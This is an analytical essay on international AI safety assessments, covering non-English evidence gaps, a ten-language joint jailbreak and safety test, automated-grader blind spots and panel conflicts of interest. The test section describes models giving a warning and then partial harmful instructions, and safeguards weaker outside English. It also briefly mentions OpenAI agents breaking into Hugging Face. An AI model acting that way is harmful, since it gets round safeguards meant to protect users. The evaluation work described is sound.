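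Sometimes no second source exists, as with a developer's own records of attackers using its models. Even when outsiders can test a result, they may need months to repeat it. In their summary of cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues rightly attribute the evidence to "security analyses by AI companies". Any other claim that only the developer has tested should carry the same kind of attribution, at least until an outside evaluator has repeated the work.

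## Evidence in languages other than English

A reference list doesn't show which documents the writers never found, and some of those are not in English. The UN Panel's July report counts 107 notable AI models from 2025, 35 from institutions in China and 59 from institutions in the United States. But of the first 146 references in the 2026 Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, one links to a page in Chinese and the other 145 to sources in English. Language also affects whether we can learn anything about users elsewhere from a safety test done in English, and whether officials who don't read English can use an assessment or point out its mistakes.

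### Chinese sources

The one Chinese page describes ByteDance's Doubao 1.5-pro model. Five of the 12 language systems in the writers' table of examples come from Chinese developers: GLM-4.5, Hunyuan-Large, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The writers could cite an English technical report for all five, probably because these developers want researchers abroad to use their models. An assessor who reads only English therefore misses little about what Chinese models can do. The first 146 references deal mostly with individual systems and capabilities, so the later ones, on risks and regulation, may include more Chinese sources.

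Evidence on risks is more scattered. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to assess the safety of many generative AI services before offering them to the public. A 2024 standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for a model to decline at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard deals mainly with content, including political content, so passing is weak evidence about risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons. Language is a smaller obstacle than secrecy, because English translations of the standard exist but regulators publish only the names of registered services, not their test results.

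For other documents, the delay depends on whether someone translates them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had published in Chinese. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published an analysis in English about a month later. Singer specialises in China's AI ecosystem, according to his author note in Singer and Munga (2026). He belonged to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, as did Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports in English on AI safety in China. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and the Chinese government nominated a member of the advisory panel.

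Bengio and colleagues name 18 industry reviewers, including leading American companies such as OpenAI and the South Korean developers LG AI Research and Naver, but no Chinese developer. DeepSeek apparently did not have the opportunity OpenAI had to correct a draft's description of its models. The team may have invited Chinese companies that declined.

The UN Panel has two members from China. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from CGAIG, a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, identifies them as Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

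Readers of English see only part of the same centre's work. The centre published its English commentary on the UN report within five days, and Liu and Yuan (2026), in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, discussed the Safety Report in English three weeks after its release. But the centre published a much fuller study, which 13 people worked on, in Chinese: Yao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"). The English commentary is still useful, and in it CGAIG asks for more work on export controls for chips, liability for damage that AI agents cause, and a common channel for reporting incidents.

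A few bilingual contributors can bring in the documents they know about, but outsiders cannot tell what they overlooked. The Safety Report's team could reduce this problem by running a search in Chinese shortly before each evidence cut-off and publishing the search terms, the databases and the number of documents found.

### What English-only searches miss in other sciences

In 2021, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues reported how much conservation evidence is missed by searching only in English. They screened about 420,000 papers in 16 other languages for tests of ways to protect wildlife and found 1,234 eligible studies, which extended the geographical coverage of the English-language evidence by 12% to 25%. These studies tended to have weaker designs, so including them improved coverage more than certainty.

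In medicine, the concern has been that leaving out studies in other languages biases reviews. A 1997 study compared clinical trials that researchers in German-speaking countries had published in English with those they had published in German. It found statistically significant results in 62% of the English-language trials and 35% of the German-language ones. The researchers who ran the trials seem to have sent their more striking results to English-language journals. However, later work on reviews of conventional medicine has found little sign that leaving out other languages systematically changes the average result.

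Missing non-English evidence probably weakens AI assessments most on questions where the answer depends on location, as it does in conservation. A coding benchmark is about as informative whether it is reported in Chinese or English, but AI's effect on jobs depends on local employers and institutions. The United Nations report describes a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and effects close to zero in Danish data. It also warns that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal work. A better search can fill only part of this gap, because nobody has done the relevant studies for many countries.

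Research on the imbalance can also miss evidence in other languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa, selected from more than 200 candidates. The African institutions leading projects were pan-African networks or were based in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Rwanda. The paper's sample search terms are in English, so the search may have missed projects documented only in French, Portuguese or Arabic.

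### A joint test in ten languages

Researchers have known for some time that safeguards can be weaker outside English. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) presents XSafety, a safety benchmark in ten languages. Widely used models tested on it were significantly less safe in the other languages than in English. A simple change to the prompt reduced ChatGPT's unsafe responses to non-English queries by 42%, so at least part of the gap was fixable.

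*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test by government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore's institute. The participants started with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules (jailbreaks), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless, to see how the models handled innocent requests. People and translation software produced over 6,000 new prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked them.

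Singapore ran all the prompts on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model then graded whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language also graded the responses, and their grades overrode the automated ones when the two differed.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. One model gave acceptable responses more than 80% of the time and the other more than 60%. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for protecting intellectual property. The models' behavior also varied by language.

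| Behaviour | Languages where the institutes noted it |
|---|---|
| Mixing languages in one response | All except English and French |
| Giving a warning, then partial or suggestive harmful instructions | Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among others |
| More invented or meaningless text | Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, among others |
| Avoiding a direct refusal, which would seem impolite | French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, among others |

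A ten-point gap between languages can mean a much higher failure rate. If a model responds acceptably to 95% of prompts in English and 85% in another language, it fails three times as often in the other language (15% of prompts, compared with 5%). An annual assessment should therefore give the failure rates as well as the gap.

Small differences within one type of harm may be due to chance, though. With 100 prompts per language and about 80% acceptable responses, two languages would need to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With all 699 prompts, about four points would be enough. These estimates treat the two sets of responses as independent samples; comparing the same prompt across languages would be more precise. Vij and colleagues based the results on a single run per language, after repeated runs in English and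 Japanese had proved sufficiently consistent.

### Translation and automated graders

A poor translation can change what a test measures. Some of the prompts kept English names, so the model received a mixture of languages, and others referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. The institutes concluded that literal translation is not enough and that test writers should adapt each prompt to the local culture. But the more they adapt the prompts, the less certain they can be that the questions are equally difficult in different languages.

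Translation also cannot add a local danger that the English test left out. The United Nations report points out, for example, that a scammer in East Africa might use AI to write messages about mobile payments in a local language. An American fraud question translated into Kiswahili could miss this.

Automated graders make large tests affordable, but they can hide a gap if they are less accurate in some languages. Suppose the grader never rejects an acceptable response but misses some of the unacceptable ones. Then:

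measured acceptability = true acceptability + (1 − true acceptability) × share of unacceptable responses missed

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 90% of responses are acceptable in English and 80% in Telugu. If an automated grader accepts a tenth of the bad responses in English and half of those in Telugu, it will report 91% and 90%, shrinking a ten-point gap to one point. A response that opens with a warning and then gives harmful instructions could easily fool a grader. Vij and colleagues consider automated grading promising as a baseline but still want people to check it, especially for subtle harms.

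Most languages also had few human graders and little cross-checking, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A result that a second native speaker has checked deserves more weight in an assessment than one from a single grader.

### Why an English result may not transfer

A model learns languages from huge amounts of general text, but developers use far fewer examples to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. If most of those examples are in English, the model may know enough Kiswahili to answer a harmful question but not have learned to refuse it as well as it would in English. The filters companies place around a model can have the same weakness.

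Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than later versions will be, because someone who asks for help with a crime and gets gibberish learns nothing useful. Once a newer model writes fluent Telugu, the same weak safeguard could let through instructions that work. In the joint test, however, an acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe, so some of the gap may reflect nonsensical answers rather than dangerous ones.

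The results are already old for a frontier assessment. Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and neither model was at the frontier when the institutes published their findings. The institutes also didn't disclose which model got which score. The 2027 Safety Report could cite the test as evidence that language gaps exist and that graders need checking, but it shouldn't apply the 10–15% figure to current models. Whenever it reports that a safeguard works, it should name the languages the safeguard was tested in. The joint test left out Arabic, Russian and Spanish, three of the six official UN languages.

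Updating the findings depends on who can rerun the tests. Adan and colleagues examined all three joint exercises published so far and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member of the network, began by annotating responses. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Kenyan staff also co-authored the report. But no published record shows Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

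Kenya might still be able to do so, because the multilingual test data and the software for running them are public. An institute with enough computing power could repeat the Kiswahili test on a newer open model by itself, but computing power is often lacking. Adan and colleagues quote a UN Development Programme estimate that 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Without those resources, Kenya has to wait for a better-equipped partner to decide that the Kiswahili results need updating.

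### Which languages the assessments appear in

The Safety Report began with a full text in English and translated summaries. The page for Bengio's interim report has the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Its update log doesn't list these translations as a later addition, so they were probably there from the start. For the first full edition, the UK government added translations into the same five languages 20 days after publication, about a week after the Paris summit. The February 2026 edition appeared in English.

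The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did better with its first report, which launched with the summary in all six UN languages and the full text in two.

| Report | Full text | Executive summary in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Safety Report, 17 May 2024 | English | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, probably the same day |
| First full Safety Report, 29 January 2025 | English | The same five, by 18 February 2025 |
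| UN Panel's report, 1 July 2026 | English and French | Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish at launch |

The summary of the United Nations report takes up three of its nearly 60 pages. It omits the full text's warning that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. At launch, the Panel's own Arabic and Spanish translations covered only the summary. A government official who relied on them could not have learned of this warning, read the sections on evidence gaps or traced a claim to its source, which would have made it hard to send in a useful correction.

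### Machine translation

Translating a whole edition by hand could take one translator about six and a half weeks. The 2026 edition has roughly 130 pages of chapters, which would contain 65,000 words if they average 500 words a page. At 2,000 words a day, the translation would take about 33 working days. If a capability doubles every four months, the report's figures for it would be too low by a further factor of about 1.3 after that delay. Several translators could share the work, but someone would have to keep their terms consistent. Software could produce a draft within hours, which people would then check.

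Technical terms are a likely source of errors. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, and a secure system as one that resists technical interference such as cyberattacks. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and Spanish and Russian also have a single common word, so a fluent translation can lose the distinction without looking wrong. English versions of China's 2024 standard differ on whether to call it a set of "safety" or "security" requirements, and an assessor who searches for only one of these words could miss it.

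Qualifications need as much care in translation as technical terms. Translating "could not rule out" as "found" would turn a cautious statement about biological weapons into an alarming one. Readers may also be unable to tell whether an error came from the translation or the original text. For example, a caption in the English commentary by CGAIG presents a July 2026 summit in Geneva as the UN Panel's first meeting, although the Panel had met in March.

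Neither assessment group seems to have explained publicly who checks its translations. The joint test is a practical model because its organisers combined software with human translators and had native speakers review the result. An AI specialist who speaks the language could review the main findings, the numbers and the glossary, which has more than 100 terms. The team could then release the rest as a labelled machine translation and keep the English paragraph numbers, so that a reader in any language can report a mistake in a particular passage. It would also need people to read the error reports in those languages.

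## Conflicts of interest and independence

It is hard to find someone who can check a claim about a new frontier model and has no ties to its developer. Most people who know such models well work for a developer, receive research money from one, or need a developer's permission to run their tests. In its July report, the UN Panel traces 91% of 2025's notable AI models to private companies and observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. An assessment group that excluded everyone with ties to industry would know less about its subject, but governments would have little reason to trust a group that ignored those ties.

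The main kinds of tie need different remedies.

| Tie | How it could affect an assessment | What would reduce the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | A member may hesitate to criticise an employer, or may be too ready to criticise a rival | Keeping the member out of decisions about either company |
| Shares | A member gains or loses money with the company, even after leaving it | Selling the shares, or staying out of decisions about the company |
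| Research funding | A grant may influence what a researcher studies, years before anyone drafts a finding | Publishing funders and amounts |
| Access to models | An evaluator who publishes bad news may not get to test the next model | A contract or law that guarantees access |
| Earlier public statements | A member may find it awkward to reach a different conclusion | Drafting teams whose members disagree |

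Employment is the easiest tie to a company to see, because public biographies nearly always mention it, but they rarely mention shares. Someone who left a company years ago may still own enough shares to care about its reputation.

### Company posts

Six of the UN Panel's 40 members hold senior posts at companies that develop or sell AI, according to the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

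| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models | Managing director for human-centric AI |
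| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing, a Spanish firm | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |

Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski helped found smaller technology firms. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud, now directs a research laboratory. Their biographies don't say whether any of them own shares.

Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the Panel's members have primary posts at big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He reports that governments disagreed about their own influence over the Panel but widely agreed on protecting it from the technology industry, and he doubts that they have succeeded.

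No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google, Microsoft and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI. When the Panel wrote its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Tadesse's employer had a financial interest in OpenAI's reputation, while Barral and Nickel worked for competitors that might benefit from harsh findings. Readers therefore can't correct for company ties by assuming that industry staff always play down risks.

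Barral's public role on the Panel shows why readers need to know about such posts. On 21 September, the news agency AFP asked Panel members about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had given a similar warning, so the question also concerned Barral's own employer. The co-chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company, also criticised alarmist rhetoric at the event. Their agreement makes it less likely that Barral was simply defending Google, but a listener who didn't know about her job could not have considered that possibility.

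Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, but the writers could reject their comments. A reviewer can still persuade a writer to soften a sentence, and readers can't see which changes companies asked for. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts with the authors' responses. The Safety Report's team could do the same with companies' comments, after removing anything confidential.

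The Safety Report's secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute and in Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The Safety Report judges how good outside tests are, and the UK institute runs some of the main ones. Google, whose AI division reviewed the edition, has previously funded research at Mila. These ties are a reason to have people who belong to neither institute review the passages on outside testing, though they don't show that anyone influenced a finding.

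### Strong views and financial interests

Bengio had taken a public position on AI risk before he led either assessment. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Donors are more likely to support LawZero if they believe today's AI agents are dangerous.

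The IPCC's policy separates bias from conflict of interest. An author who firmly holds an opinion, but would not gain personally if it prevailed, has a bias, which the IPCC manages by appointing authors with different perspectives. Under this policy, Bengio's signatures would not disqualify him from chairing an assessment, although his post at LawZero would belong on a disclosure form.

A balanced team is a sensible remedy in AI assessments as well, because almost every expert has said something in public about the risks. The Safety Report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies. But balance matters most among the writers, because advisers only comment on drafts. A writing team that mostly shared the chair's view could hear Narayanan's objections and still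 settle every close question the same way.

### How far the two groups overlap

At least five of the UN Panel's members worked on the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. Bengio chaired it, Hoda Heidari was one of the writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran to the advisory panel. The UN nominated Amandeep Singh Gill to the same advisory panel, and he now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

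Some overlap is hard to avoid, and it helps each group learn from the other's mistakes. The cost is that agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each group would report a certain finding with a probability of 90% if it were true and 30% if it were false, and a reader starts with even odds. One report raises the reader's confidence to 75%. A second report raises it to 90% if the two groups worked independently, but leaves it at 75% if the second simply repeated the first:

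independent: (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.90

repeated: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

The Panel is partly independent of the 2025 edition, because 35 of its members had no listed role in that edition. Shared sources, such as Epoch AI's benchmark scores, probably reduce this independence more than shared members do.

Someone who wants a second opinion on a Safety Report finding should check what evidence the UN Panel cites for it. If both cite the same measurement, two groups have found it credible, but the reader still has only one measurement.

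### What UN Panel members must disclose

The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must keep disclosing them throughout their term. The Assembly also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. This stops one company from dominating the Panel but does not limit industry's total share, so employees of 20 companies could fill all 40 seats.

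During the negotiations, one draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft, dated 24 June (United Nations, 2025), made disclosure compulsory and removed those adjectives. The final text still covers potential conflicts, since it refers to interests that "may" affect a member's judgement. It is less clear whether it covers a tie that a member considers harmless but an outsider would find suspicious.

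The Assembly did not say who should examine the disclosures, whether to publish them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The Panel's bureau (the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs) therefore has to write the rules of procedure, which will apply to its own members, including Bengio. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments approves the conflict-of-interest policy.

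Neither the members' declarations nor any rules of procedure appear to be public. According to the Inquirer, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Their staff presumably saw what the candidates disclosed, but nobody has announced what the staff did with that information.

The members are "experts on mission", a legal status for people who carry out tasks for the UN without being its employees. They promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, which would include an employer. But an employee usually knows what would please or embarrass the company without being told.

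When Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members in February, he described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a United Nations transcript. This describes the capacity in which they serve, but a listener could easily have thought that none of them worked for an AI company. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* says the post is unpaid, so members depend on other income, and an employer may in effect pay for the time they spend on the Panel. A modest fee would help members from poorer institutions and make the work less dependent on employers.

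Some relevant ties are to donors rather than employers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to bring conflicts to light, so an acknowledged conflict is not evidence that a finding is slanted.

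Ties of this kind can also be indirect. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. This seems unlikely to have made Bengio favour the company, since he often warns about AI agents of the kind it sells. But readers should be able to find such a link in a published declaration and judge it for themselves.

### The July 2026 critique

A week after the Panel released its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the Panel had not shown how it protects itself from companies or governments. They objected that the Panel asked the public to trust it without publishing the information that would justify trust. They said they were not alleging capture and did not doubt the members' integrity.

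The UN discloses too little about the Panel's funding. It names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. It does not publish how much each gave, which contributions were in kind, or whether any came with conditions. The General Assembly had asked for voluntary contributions to be "made public", and a list of names meets that request only in a narrow sense. The amounts matter because the Panel would find it much harder to risk offending a donor that gave 90% of the four donors' total than one that gave a quarter.

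Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel for presenting a "smoothed" consensus, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. Omitting disagreement makes conflicts of interest harder to assess. If the report showed that several members disputed a finding about company safeguards, readers could check whether those members worked for companies.

The Panel also relies heavily on what Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about capabilities, even though it warns that developers largely design their own safety tests. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark in the Panel's chart of progress. Epoch AI runs it, but OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged this only after releasing the benchmark. FrontierMath scores are still useful, but the Panel should have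 told readers about the funding.

*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a flyingpenguin blog post, makes a similar complaint about a box on dangerous cyber capabilities. According to the post, the box bases its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on two Anthropic web pages and a post by one of the company's partners. If so, the Panel could easily have improved the box by citing the UK AI Security Institute's own test of Mythos Preview, published in April, almost three months before the Panel's report.

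The critique is less convincing on the choice of topics. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research of some prominent members, and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. But the section on human rights, information and democracy takes up about three pages, as does the one on security and the environment. In the executive summary, abusive deepfakes and harm to users' mental health come before catastrophic outcomes.

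In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) also thinks the Panel's claims to independence need more support, but he argues that its assumptions follow the UN's long-standing promotion of AI adoption and private investment. The two criticisms are compatible because the report could overstate both the dangers and the benefits. Readers could assess both criticisms more easily if the Panel explained how its members chose and ranked the topics.

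The UN does not appear to have replied to Tucker and colleagues point by point. Its *FAQ*, written before the July report, says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This answers the question in the critique about whether governments filter the text, but not the objections about declarations, donors or disagreement.

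Tucker and colleagues disclose at the end of their article that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The publisher, Tech Policy Press, adds that it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Like the UN, the authors and publisher give no amounts. Commentators can reasonably disclose less than a body that advises governments, but this example shows how hard it is to find an informed critic with no relevant ties.

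### Three ways to handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three established bodies. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

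| Body | Who can see a declaration | What a conflict can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone | Limits on the expert's role; employees of drug companies generally cannot take part in evaluations |
| World Health Organization | Staff see the full form; others see the relevant interests | Full participation, partial participation or exclusion |
| IPCC | The committee and its advisers | An author who cannot resolve a conflict cannot serve |
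| UN Panel | Unclear | No published rule |

People may be more candid when only a committee will read their disclosure forms, and confidentiality can protect members who might face pressure at home if their finances became public. But outsiders have to trust the committee. That is easier at the IPCC, where governments approved the rules and can question how the committee applies them. The UN Panel's critics have nothing comparable to examine.

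The medicines agency's model was designed for experts who judge one drug at a time, so the agency can usually identify the company that stands to gain. A chapter on AI and employment, by contrast, affects hundreds of companies, and almost every computer scientist has a link to one of them. Applying the agency's ban on company employees would remove at least the six members with senior industry posts, or 15% of the Panel.

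Tucker and colleagues prefer public, itemised declarations, which seem practical for a group of 40 people. Each member could publish a page listing current and recent employers, research funders, board seats and shareholdings in AI companies, with amounts in broad bands. The Safety Report's team could ask the same of its chair, lead writers and chapter leads. The report already prints contributors' affiliations and marks company sources with an asterisk, but neither practice shows who owns shares.

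Tucker and colleagues point out that a declaration is useful only if someone acts on it. They propose a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. At least some of the committee's members should come from outside the Panel, because colleagues who have to finish a report together may be reluctant to exclude one another.

### Independence from governments

Governments have interests in these assessments too. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine abstained and raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel's only Russian member, Neznamov, chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and works for a state-controlled bank. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, also has a government role,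 as chair of an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

The United States voted against the appointments. According to the Inquirer, its representative objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and to the possible influence of authoritarian governments. Publishing the declarations would have let other governments judge whether the complaint had merit, though it would probably not have changed the US vote, because the US government also opposed the Panel's existence.

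Funding is another source of influence. The General Assembly gave the Panel's secretariat no new budget and invited donations from states, companies and foundations. When Guterres was asked in February how the UN could pay for the work, he said he was sure there would be many ways to find funds. In the July report, the secretariat thanks its four donors and writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Spain had also helped lead the negotiations on the founding resolution and offered to host the first in-person meeting. None of this suggests that Spain influenced the text, but a Panel that depends on a few governments could find it harder to criticise their policies.

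Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supports a particular output. They also want a clear separation between the scientific work and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat and has its own policies to promote. Oweke writes that governments had wanted to keep the secretariat out of that office and limit the UN to administrative and logistical help. In practice, the office handles coordination, fundraising and communications, and the UN also offers "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it.

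The July report describes one safeguard. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the ITU, but does not state whom they answered to. The Panel could easily apply the same rule to them.

A drawback of complete separation from governments is that officials are more likely to use an assessment they helped shape. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration during the negotiations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stronger link, in which an advisory council could have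 amended the report by a two-thirds majority and would have approved the final version by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority.

That rule would have stopped a single government from blocking the report, but it would also have let a large group of governments rewrite a scientific finding. The same proposal included notes of dissenting opinions, which seem a better way to involve governments because a country could explain its objection next to the finding without changing it. The Safety Report's government nominees already have a weaker role, since they can only advise Bengio.

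Governments can also control access to the evidence. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control order to make Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. During that time, outside researchers who relied on ordinary access could not test either model, however independent they were.

### Whether company staff should take part

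Excluding company employees would make an assessment look more independent and might make some of its findings tougher, but it would also remove people who can spot technical mistakes that academics would miss. A researcher at a frontier developer may know that a benchmark has become too easy, or that a safeguard fails in a way nobody has published. The IPCC has accepted oil company employees as authors, on the view that disclosure and a balanced team can manage the conflict of interest.

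The case for excluding company employees is stronger in AI than in climate science, because an AI company's employee may be the only person in the discussion who has seen the evidence. If colleagues accept a claim such as "our newer model no longer does this", the company has influenced the finding without publishing anything.

How much influence company employees have on the UN Panel depends on how many members must support a finding, which the members have not disclosed. If a finding needed support from two-thirds of the 40 members (27), the six with senior industry posts could not block it by themselves. If it needed 90% (36), any five members could block it.

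The Panel could keep these members' expertise while limiting their influence over findings about their own industry. They could answer factual questions in writing, and the Panel could publish the answers. They could also draft sections where their employers have little at stake, such as AI in agriculture. But they would not help draft or approve findings about their employer, a direct competitor, or a company in which their employer has invested. For the September brief on OpenAI, this rule would have excluded Barral, Nickel and Tadesse, and perhaps Savarese because of Salesforce's investment in Anthropic. At least 36 members would still have been available to write it.
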